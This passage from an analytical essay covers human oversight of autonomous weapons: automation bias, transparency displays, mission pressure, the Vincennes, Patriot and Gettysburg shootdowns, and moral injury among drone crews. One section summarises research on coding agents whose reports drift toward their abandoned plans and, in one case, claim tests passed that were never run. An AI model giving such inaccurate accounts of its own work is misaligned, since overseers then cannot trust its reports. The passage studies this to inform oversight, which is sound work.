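| Wrong attacks stopped | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong attacks approved | 10 | 13 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 82 |

The operator makes seven more correct decisions, but if a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a needless stop, the total loss rises from 105 to 122. A test that measured only accuracy would therefore rank the worse display higher.

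Transparency may help operators least when the machine is reliable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared a more reliable decision aid with a less reliable one, at two levels of transparency. As Tatasciore and colleagues summarise the results, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but did not stop them from accepting too much wrong advice from the more reliable one. People may not have examined the reasons for its advice closely enough. An operator whose weapon fails once in 200 runs could likewise stop reading the reasons for its actions long before the first failure.

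### Confidence and known limits

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from knowing how sure a machine is. About half the students saw a label on each recommendation showing whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels made no overall difference to performance. When the software was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its bad advice, but they also rejected more of its good advice and took longer to decide.

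In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an automated aid while dealing with ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, a common strategy among them was to disagree with every low-confidence recommendation, including the correct ones.

Labels are also too vague for the rule about when to stop an attack. If an operator should stop any attack with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, she needs to know whether "somewhat confident" means 80% or 95%. Numbers might not be enough either. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether images contained mostly blue or mostly orange dots, and giving an aid's certainty as a percentage or a ratio did not help them use it better.

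Telling people in advance about a machine's weaknesses has at best a small effect. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, one group learned about the system's weakness. The match between trust and performance in that group differed reliably only from that of people who had seen no examples, and on only three of six performance measures. The benefit was therefore less consistent than the study's main finding might suggest.

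Each participant judged one of five sets of 15 cases. The choice of set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, and the introductory information added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how well the system was doing. But part of the 31% may be an artefact. If everyone's trust stays near 70 out of 100, the gap will automatically be wider for sets in which the system does badly. The choice of set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

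Participants' calibration did not improve with experience, perhaps because they never learned which of the system's answers were right. They also gave nearly identical ratings for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so they may not have distinguished between the three. The study gives some support to training weapons crews on varied cases and revealing the right answers afterwards, rather than relying on a longer briefing.

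### When the machine's own account is wrong

A clear display can still be wrong. When the software follows hand-written rules, engineers can connect the display directly to the value that triggers the next action. If the software stores "dive at 14:00:30", the display can show that time, and the munition will dive then unless something changes the value.

A learned classifier has no equivalent value that shows its reasons. Its output comes from a calculation with perhaps millions of numbers, so engineers add a second program to estimate which parts of the picture mattered most. That estimate can be wrong. The program might highlight a vehicle's outline when the classification depended on a shadow beside it. Puscas warns that LIME, a well-known tool for producing such explanations, has sometimes been unreliable.

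A language model can describe its own behaviour, but that description is also generated text and is not guaranteed to match what the model did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined this in coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs for software developers. They compared each agent's stated plan and final report with a log that the surrounding software recorded automatically, using 5,851 real work sessions containing 355,942 actions.

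On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, the typical report made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so even a completely honest report of that length could cover only about 7% of the log. A developer would probably not want a sentence about every file the agent opened.

More worryingly, the study also found that agents' reports resembled what they had done when they followed their plans, but the further they departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plans. This suggests that a report may be most misleading when a person most needs to know what changed. The researchers do not claim that the agents intended to deceive anyone, and their comparison used only six broad types of action, so it may miss many differences.

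Some claims had no support in the log. For example, one agent reported that all tests had passed although it had not run any. The researchers checked by hand 99 claims that simple matching rules could not place, and found support for 36. Because the claims were selected this way, the proportion does not apply to reports in general. A language model that checked the same claims accepted 66, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. This is a reason to be cautious about having one model check another's account.

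The study provides only limited evidence about weapons. All the sessions involved coding, and 83% used a single product, Claude Code. The language model that extracted plans and claims came from the same family as most of the agents. The comparison with plans covered only the 2,327 sessions that had a recoverable plan, a log and a report. A munition with a classifier and a few rules does not write reports, so the findings are more relevant to a commander who asks a language model to summarise what a group of drones has done.

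The agents' plans may be more relevant to a display of intent. On average, agents abandoned about 28% of their stated steps. Sessions with larger departures were no more likely to end with a developer changing the agent's code, so many departures were probably harmless or even sensible. But an operator may let an attack continue because the screen shows a particular target. If the munition then switches to another, her decision no longer applies to the attack it is about to make. Designers could make the munition alert the operator to any change of target and wait another ten seconds before diving.

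Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing people an agent's plan and log alongside its report. A weapon's operator has no time to compare all three while the munition dives. Engineers could instead compare planned and actual behaviour in trials, then tell the operator how often the two matched, for example "the munition attacked the announced target in 492 of 500 runs".

### Delay, overload and handover

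A status message that was accurate when sent may be out of date when it arrives. If messages take three seconds to arrive, one that reads "dive in 5 seconds" reaches the operator two seconds before the dive. Giving the clock time of the dive instead would avoid that confusion. The screen should also show the age of its latest message, because a plan that stays on screen after the link fails can look current.

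Ships that people supervise from shore raise similar problems. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of them and reports that delayed or degraded video can make a situation harder to interpret and lead operators to different decisions in identical encounters. In one simulator test, an operator used radar alone, then radar with a narrow camera view. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious and safer manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply, and said afterwards that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier assessment. This account seems to come from one person, so it can only illustrate the problem.

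Under one proposal, a single person would supervise six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes an hour on each and leaving it unwatched for the other 50. According to Zhang and colleagues, current interfaces make it hard to monitor even one ship effectively. More detailed displays could make this worse, since showing three levels of information for each of six ships would give the operator 18 sets to follow.

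Handover is also difficult. An operator supervising a ship can take control unnecessarily, take it at the wrong time or fail to take it. She also faces the out-of-the-loop problem, and data may arrive faster than she can absorb it. Zhang and colleagues propose a display that adjusts its detail to the danger and to her workload. This could help, but the display might also hide the one reason she needs to see. They also found that explanations improve people's understanding more consistently than their trust.

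A munition's operator usually intervenes by aborting or choosing a new target rather than by taking over the flying. This requires less skill but also allows less time. A ship's operator, by comparison, may have several minutes before a collision.

Puscas describes two military cases in which displays contributed to disaster. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Its Aegis display was too complex and gave the crew the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards them. The crew also trusted the system too much. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down allied aircraft. Their displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and operators had ten seconds to veto an engagement. Adding more information to the screen might have made matters worse in these cases.

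A simpler screen can hide complexity that the operator needs to understand. Puscas reports that many specialists reject the idea that good interface design can reduce a complex system to something manageable. One expert told her that in command centres, often nothing happens for a long time and then something happens suddenly, and that it is hard to make sense of however good the interface is.

### A warning without the means to act

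Puscas argues that an interface should let an operator observe a system, predict its behaviour and influence it. A display of what the system will do next helps with the first two, but influencing the system requires the power to intervene, which a display alone cannot provide.

The supervisor in the earlier example stopped 32% of wrong attacks. Suppose a good display lets her see every attack begin, recognise 85% of the wrong ones and decide in time on 90% of those. If 80% of her commands get through, she stops about 61% of wrong attacks. If jamming means only 10% of her commands get through, she stops about 8%, less than the 32% she stopped with the poor display and the better link.

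Jamming near the munition can block the operator's commands while the display continues to arrive. She could then learn ten seconds in advance that the munition is going to hit the bus and be unable to stop it. The warning is useful only if she can pass it to someone who can still act, such as a platoon commander who can keep his soldiers away from the road. She probably has no way to warn the bus driver.

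## Pressure to complete the mission

*Mission pressure* is whatever pushes people to finish a task when they have reason to stop and check. An operator may see that a munition is about to hit a bus and have a working abort command, but still hesitate because her commander has asked about the strike twice, a platoon is waiting to cross the road, and the target could drive off at any moment. Mission pressure has at least four parts, which often occur together.

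| Source of pressure | How it works | At the munition's console |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | People decide before they have checked | The dive leaves 12 seconds |
| Fear of being hit | Holding fire looks deadly | The vehicle may carry rockets that can reach the platoon |
| Orders and expectations | Stopping requires an explanation, and carrying on does not | The commander is watching the same video |
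| A plan already under way | Other people have acted on the assumption that the attack will happen | The platoon has left its cover |

### How pressure moves the threshold

In the earlier example of the stopping rule, a needless stop counted as 1 unit of harm and a wrong attack as 9, so the operator's threshold for stopping was a 10% chance of error. If pressure makes a needless stop feel three times as bad, her threshold rises to 25%. If it feels nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and she will let an attack proceed unless she thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right.

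Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a wrong attack does 9 units of harm while a needless stop does 1. If pressure to complete the mission makes a needless stop feel nine times as bad as it really is, the operator lets the attack proceed. The expected harm is then 2.7 units, compared with 0.7 if she had stopped it.

But the pressure may reflect a real danger. If the vehicle carries rockets that could kill the platoon, a needless stop may really do nine times as much harm as usual. The average harm from stopping would then be 6.3, and she would be right to let the attack go ahead. Her dread of explaining an abort to her commander, however, has no bearing on how much the abort would harm the platoon. He can reduce that dread by promising beforehand not to punish honest mistakes, though some operators may then abort too readily.

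A shortage of time affects the operator's estimate but does not change the threshold. She cannot gather the evidence that would change her mind, so she acts on whatever she believed when the dive began.

### Seeing the expected event

*Scenario fulfilment* means interpreting new information as a sign of the event one already expects. A crew often has good reason to expect an attack and should take that expectation into account, but it makes an error when it lets the expectation change what it thinks it has seen.

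In a hypothetical case, a ship's crew believes there is a 90% chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. The aircraft is climbing, which is five times as likely for an airliner as for an attacker, so the crew should lower its estimate to about 64%. If expecting an attack leads a crew member to misread the climb as a descent, which is five times as likely for an attacker, the crew's estimate rises to about 98%. The expectation has counted twice, once as a starting belief and once as false evidence for that belief.

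A crew that shows automation bias follows a machine that is wrong. With scenario fulfilment, the machine may be right and the crew may misread it. Making people trust machines less would help with automation bias but could worsen scenario fulfilment.

*Plan continuation* means keeping to a plan after the reasons for it no longer apply. The munition's operator would be doing this if she heard and understood that the rocket crew had left the vehicle and prisoners were now inside it, but still let the dive go ahead.

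Some evidence for plan continuation comes from airliners approaching Dallas–Fort Worth in stormy weather. *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) found that pilots were more likely to fly into a storm when they were close to the airport, behind another aircraft or running late. Some of this behavior may be reasonable, since an aircraft ahead that gets through is some evidence that the route is safe. Running late is harder to justify as a reason to enter a storm, because it doesn't make the storm less dangerous.

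### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had entered Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz after reports that speedboats were attacking merchant vessels. Its crew had good reason to fear an air attack, since Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American warship, the *Stark*, the year before.

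*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reconstructs the shootdown from the official investigation and later studies. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar.

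Investigators for the Navy and Congress attributed the mistake partly to scenario fulfilment. Later researchers put more weight on the display and on the amount of information the crew had to absorb. Aegis showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. During a battle, someone had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times, in their head, on paper or with a calculator.

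A more specific explanation is that the crew mistook the airliner's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude. Another is that they looked up the wrong aircraft. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number, 4131, and reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have heard, accurately, that it was descending.

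If Dotterway is right, the mix-up could have led the crew to report a descent without any psychological bias. But scenario fulfilment may still explain why nobody challenged the report, since a descending aircraft was what they feared.

Manual operation would not have saved the airliner, because people made the decision to fire. Waiting another minute might have saved it, because the aircraft would have kept climbing and a second look at its altitude could have exposed the mistake. But in that minute, a real attacker flying at 200 metres a second would have come 12 kilometres closer, which could have been enough for it to launch its weapons. An arrow on the screen showing climb or descent would have given the same information without the delay.

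### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft in about ten days. Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, gives the best account of what went wrong. The table draws on Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) and on Ding.

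| | British Tornado, March 23 | US Navy F/A-18, early April |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A missile of the kind that homes in on radars | A ballistic missile, which did not exist |
| What the crew believed | The battery was under attack and could fire in self-defence | A missile might be coming, so the launchers should be ready |
| How long they had | About one minute to decide | No further decision before launch, then a few moments to abort |
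| Deaths | Two | One |

The one-minute figure comes from the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. It is longer than the ten seconds that Puscas gives for vetoing a Patriot engagement, perhaps because the two figures cover different parts of the process.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to slow Patriot down by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found none, and hit the F/A-18. Hawley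 doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had shot at.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and suspects that the board was judging with hindsight. The director's mistake resembles those of the airline pilots who gave their autopilot a valid instruction without realising how it would respond in its current mode.

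Semi-automatic mode would probably have saved the F/A-18, since the director did not intend to fire. It might not have saved the Tornado, because a crew that trusted the software could simply have approved its advice. Keeping automatic fire for missiles and requiring approval for aircraft would not have helped, because the software had classified both aircraft as missiles.

Slower operation is more dangerous when enemy missiles are also in the air. Patriot units in that war successfully engaged ballistic missiles nine times, and Hawley thinks such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control each step. When a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud in 1991, the missile hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers, over nine times as many people as died in the two shootdowns. A military could easily lose more lives by slowing Patriot down than by leaving it alone, even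 though few missiles hit a full barracks and manual approval would not have lost all nine interceptions.

The Air Force controlled Patriot's operations, and after the F/A-18 was lost, it forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that the Army was lucky to face no more ballistic missiles.

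(Ding counts three "friendly fire" incidents in 12 engagements, where Hawley counts two in 11. The extra one is an encounter in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody died.)

### Trained to trust

Patriot crews had learned to trust the software long before 2003. Their units came out of the 1991 Gulf War convinced that the system had performed superbly against Iraqi Scuds, though some scientists disputed this. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes a culture that emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

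Tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training covered little of this. Instructors drilled crews in fixed routines and certified those who performed them well. According to Hawley, the Army also shortened training after 1991 and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

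These crews were in what Hawley, borrowing from the design researcher Donald Norman, calls the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, where a system is too automated for its operators to stay practised and alert but not reliable enough to run without them. Its software is "brittle", meaning it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations, so operators have to handle those. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

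Pressure is most harmful in that minute. An operator who spends it working out what is happening has no time to question the software, and she has learned that good crews agree quickly. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

He had already warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, and a member of the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But the paper was not published until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific the original predictions were.

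Since 2003, instructors have taught crews that the system can be wrong and shown them how to query its classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He still supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm operators who insist on checking everything. He advises building trust gradually, from experience of when the system works and when it fails, and training crews on difficult cases.

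### The contrast with Aegis

The Navy's practice with Aegis is the usual counterexample to Patriot. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre describes how Aegis crews write rules in advance for how the system should treat different threats and choose how much of an engagement to automate. The ship cannot fire until someone turns a key. Patriot's automatic mode was closer to all or nothing, and Hawley complains that it gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

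Aegis practice therefore protects better against an unintended launch, like the one that killed the F/A-18's pilot. If the standby order had worked like the Navy's key, with a separate step for permission to fire, the director could have readied his launchers safely.

Aegis offers less protection when crews deliberately fire at a target they have misidentified. The *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship, and so was the cruiser that shot down an American jet in 2024.

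### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Navy published its investigation a year later (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025).

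The crew was under several kinds of pressure that day. The strike group had just carried out its first attack on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was firing missiles and drones at ships, and the Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. According to Air Force Times, commanders then reassigned strike aircraft to defend the ships, which so surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, that he raised concerns with his superiors.

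The ship's systems did not show the jets as friendly. Link 16, the network that American ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the equipment for identifying friend or foe had been failing intermittently for weeks. Operators tagged the two jets as "unknown" and later misidentified the one they hit as an anti-ship cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and did not restore it until shortly before firing, and that the radar plane overhead also had problems.

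The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that Link 16 and the identification equipment were working. If both beliefs had been true, an approaching object that gave no friendly signal would very probably have been hostile. Like silence on the munition's link, the missing signal was much weaker evidence once the equipment was faulty, but the people on watch did not know about the fault.

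It is unclear how long Hodges had to decide. Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds, according to Fortune (2024). After the first launch, at 11:25 p.m. GMT, a military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, and the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

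Those five minutes look like plan continuation, because the engagement stayed formally open after the grounds for shooting no longer held. Confusion would explain the delay about as well, since investigators also found that people were unsure what the ship was firing at and ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

Investigators held Hodges responsible. They concluded that he was wrong to fire given all the information available to him, that he had a poor grasp of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain a good one. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft to be friendly. But investigators also blamed the ship's lack of practice with the rest of the group. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the other ships.

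Requiring a human decision would have changed nothing, because the captain had already made one. Waiting would probably have saved the second jet, since the radio call came within about a minute of the first launch. It might also have saved the first if someone had used the time to check which aircraft were still in the air.

If the track had been a real missile, waiting could have made it more likely to hit the ship. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, and that the ship has time for two shots if it fires at once but only one if it waits. The chance that a missile gets through is then 4% if the ship fires at once and 20% if it waits. If a hit on a ship is 50 times as bad as losing a jet, and waiting always reveals a friendly aircraft, firing at once is the better choice whenever the chance that the track is hostile exceeds about 11%.

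On those figures, a captain who believes a missile is coming should not wait, and urging all captains to be patient would get some ships hit. It is better to correct the captain's estimate before the emergency, by telling the crew that the identification equipment is broken and which jets have yet to land, because this uses none of the final seconds.

### Crews or procurement?

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that accounts like these start too late. He argues that the way militaries buy software sets crews up to fail, in three steps:

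1. A contractor and procurement officials fix the requirements at the beginning, with little input from people who will operate the system in combat.
2. Operators first try the system near the end, and discover confusing screens or situations that nobody foresaw.
3. By then, changes are too expensive, so the military fields the system and leaves the crew to cope.

Engineers call this sequence the "waterfall" model because information flows in one direction. Aegis was developed this way. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalls screaming at his boss about it in the 1970s, without success. He says the Navy would review a requirements document and then meet the engineers for a few hours.

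Jaffe's memory may be biased in his favor, but government auditors found related problems in how the Navy had tested Aegis. Their report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but they had finished their interviews in March 1988, before it happened, so hindsight probably had little influence on their findings. Test crews could often work out the direction, timing and type of a simulated attack, so the tests provide little evidence of how people use a display when they are frightened and surprised.

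Ding's evidence on Patriot is at least as strong. Patriot's trouble telling friend from foe had appeared in training exercises, and in 2005 a Pentagon advisory panel said it was puzzled that nobody had produced a robust fix. Hawley's inquiry began as a study of whether operators were vigilant enough, but ended up tracing their failures to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

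The *Gettysburg* case also fits this pattern. The fault in the ship's identification system affected other ships too, and the Navy told reporters that it had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, according to TWZ.

But bad software cannot be the whole explanation. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, many with similar technical problems, and the public record describes no other that shot down a friendly jet. The *Gettysburg* differed in how little it had trained with its group and in what its crew believed that night. Similarly, other crews used the same Aegis display as the *Vincennes* without destroying an airliner, though few faced an ambiguous aircraft during a battle.

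Ding's evidence for better development is also thin. His example is software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its engineers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours, which shows that such contact can produce quick repairs. But the operation lasted only 17 days, and a scheduling error would have diverted an aircraft rather than destroyed one.

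The two explanations are compatible. Designers determine how much a crew can find out in one minute, while pressure and training affect how the crew handles what it hasn't found out. Redesigning a display may take years, but a commander can tell the next watch about a broken identification system today. Blaming only the crew is still a mistake. By Ding's count, the Navy's official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company that built the system, so people who read only that report would have had little reason to ask for an arrow on the screen.

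### A caution from Kuwait

On March 1, 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E jets were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had fired by mistake, and surface-to-air missiles were suspected first. The Patriot shootdowns made it easy to imagine that an automated battery was responsible.

Two days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) repeats the report and adds that Central Command would not comment on whether Kuwaiti planes were involved. The Journal relied on three people familiar with the early findings, and Reuters could not confirm their account, according to the Greek news site Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία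 F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Central Command's wording does not contradict the Journal's account, since a fighter on patrol is also part of a country's air defences.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the US Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as lost to friendly fire. That settles which side fired, but not whether a pilot or a ground battery did. The US military does not appear to have published a final finding on that point, so the pilot remains the most likely explanation but has not been confirmed.

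The pressure on the Kuwaitis is easier to establish. An Iranian drone had just got through their defences and killed six American soldiers at a port, and a source told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when the jets appeared on their radar. If the report is right, a person in a cockpit chose to launch each missile, so a rule requiring human approval for every shot would have made no difference. It might have helped to fly closer and identify the jets by eye, or to wait for a controller to confirm them. But if the jets had been Iranian, the delay would have given them more time to reach a target.

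## What falls on the people who can only watch

When an operator's abort command no longer gets through, mission pressure can't affect her decisions because she has none left to make. But the video may keep arriving, and she may see the munition hit a bus. She then has to live with what she saw, and an investigator may ask why she did not stop the strike.

None of the studies described here sampled operators of autonomous weapons. The nearest evidence covers military crews who fly drones by remote control and analysts who study the drones' video. Analysts who can only report what they see are in a position more like that of an autonomous weapon's operator than crews who aim and fire their own missiles. But in both jobs people choose the targets, so the studies cannot show what it is like to watch a machine choose one.

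### Strain on remote crews

*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compared two surveys of US Air Force crews who flew Predator and Reaper drones from bases in the United States.

| | 2010 survey | 2012 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 670 | 1,094 |
| Estimated response rate | 39% | 49% |
| High distress | about 20% | 10.7% |
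| High level of PTSD symptoms | 5% | 1.6% |

"High distress" meant at least 63 points out of 180 on a 45-item questionnaire. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the threshold was 50 on a checklist scored from 17 to 85. These scores indicate risk and are not diagnoses. In 2010, 2% of non-combatant airmen at the same installation had a high PTSD score, and estimates for soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan were 12–17%. Crews in the 2012 survey mostly attributed their stress to staff shortages, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours.

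Half the crews did not reply in 2012, and people with symptoms may have been less willing to answer, even anonymously. But the true rate would reach 12% only if about 22% of those who did not reply had high PTSD scores, so it is fairly safe to conclude that these crews had fewer symptoms than returning soldiers.

It is less clear that their health improved between the surveys. The researchers handed out paper forms at the bases in 2010 and used a website in 2012. In the second survey, 58% of participants had been in their posts for two years or less, compared with 36% in the first, which gave many of them less time to witness strikes.

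Other studies report different results. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review, claims that drone operators have PTSD about as often as some combat troops, and cites a rate of 8.2% within 24 months among US Army operators. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* reports no clinical PTSD among Israeli operators, though its sample was small and had no comparison group. Tennies (2019) concludes from studies of American drone crews and intelligence staff that many suffered from burnout, distress or PTSD. Researchers used different samples and measures, and an average for a whole force can hide a large difference between someone who has watched a family die and someone who has watched empty roads for a year.

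A study that Congress has ordered from the Pentagon may allow better comparisons. It must compare drone pilots and people who analyse combat imagery with aircrew in conventional combat and in non-combat roles. The study must consider the "remote witnessing of lethal operations", according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the final draft of the law also covered civilian staff.

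### Moral injury

*Moral injury* is lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something one believes to be wrong. It can involve guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal, and a person can suffer it without having been in danger. Drone crews are exposed to it partly because their aircraft usually stay over the target after a strike. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes crews watching people carry away bleeding survivors or gather bodies into blankets. A munition's camera stops working on impact, so its operator sees the aftermath only if another aircraft films it. Not seeing it may spare the operator some distress, or leave her wondering for years whether anyone survived.

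Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, used survey answers from about 370 people in the Air Force's remote crews to compare 16 types of remotely witnessed event with scores on a nine-item scale of moral injury. Events that involved non-combatants or a feeling of responsibility were most strongly linked to moral injury, especially to distress about things witnessed. Exposure to combat events was about twice as strongly linked to moral injury as support from colleagues and leaders. Leaders' support mattered most for feelings of betrayal.

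These links may look stronger than they are. The scale was meant to identify exposure to events that people consider wrong, so someone who has watched civilians die may score high on both measures because both include questions about that event. The survey also missed anyone who had already left the job because of what they had seen.

Feeling responsible may be harmful whether or not the feeling is accurate. Chappelle and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,700 US soldiers in which those who saw themselves as responsible for killing had more PTSD symptoms. An operator with an abort button on her screen could easily blame herself for a death, even if jamming would have kept the button from working.

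### What control does to stress

Experiments on perceived control suggest that people find an unpleasant event less stressful if they believe they can influence it. In 1970 James Geer and colleagues gave volunteers painful electric shocks and, halfway through, shortened the shocks for everyone. Volunteers who believed their quick reactions had shortened the shocks showed smaller stress responses in their skin than the others did. At about the same time, David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to bursts of loud noise. Some had a button that would stop the noise, though the experimenters asked them not to use it unless they had to. Hardly anyone pressed it, yet afterwards these participants persisted longer with unsolvable puzzles and made fewer proofreading errors than those without a button.

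Feedback matters too. Jay Weiss gave pairs of rats identical shocks that only one of each pair could end or avoid. The helpless rats developed more stomach ulcers, and the rats with control did better still when a signal confirmed that their response had worked. For an operator, the closest equivalent of that signal would be an acknowledgement of her abort command.

A broken abort button may therefore comfort an operator as long as she believes it works. Giving her false reassurance would still be a bad idea, because she might press the button and wait when she could have radioed a warning, and she might later believe she had pressed it too late. The experiments also concern harm to the participant, so they provide little evidence about guilt over harm to somebody else.

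### Ways of coping

People who supervise unreliable machines develop habits to make up for the machines' faults. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a study by Chu and colleagues of 26 safety drivers, who sit in self-driving test cars to prevent accidents. The drivers steered or braked in anticipation, took over early and relied on tips from one another. Of these habits, an operator without working controls can only rely on tips. Her other options mostly change what she knows or feels, or who else knows about the problem.

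She may check the same picture repeatedly. This is useful if she can pass on what she finds, for instance to a platoon near the road. Otherwise, it makes her feel that she is doing something and leaves her with more to remember.

An operator may detach herself and treat the people on the screen as shapes. Detachment could help her finish a shift, but emotional numbing is also a symptom of PTSD, so a commander should not assume she is well because she seems untroubled.

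Deferring to the machine can protect an operator from guilt, because she can tell herself that the software's judgment was better than hers. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that relying on a machine's assessment may make people feel that they have acted reasonably and legitimately. But a habit of deferring also makes her less useful during the next attack, when her abort command may work.

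She may also ask a superior for orders. While she can still abort, ten seconds spent asking can use up the time she has to intervene. Once she can no longer abort, she loses nothing by asking, and the superior may have some other way to help.

### The Uruzgan strike, 2010

Early on February 21, 2010, three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians drove through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. The commander of a US Special Forces team searching the village of Khod came to believe that the vehicles held Taliban fighters on their way to attack him. American helicopters struck them, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The strike involved no autonomous weapon, but it is instructive because many people watched for hours and some of them had doubts.

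The video came from a Predator drone whose crew sat in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent their observations to the crew by chat. The crew then radioed the team's air controller, who was with the commander. The screeners had no authority over the crew and could not speak to the controller.

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on the investigation's transcripts and interviews, lets readers follow what happened to each doubt.

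| Time | What people watching the video thought | What reached the commander's team |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | Screeners reported one child, then two | "Two possible children" |
| 07:10 | Screeners thought the vehicles were leaving, and were too far away to be outflanking the team | Nothing from the screeners |
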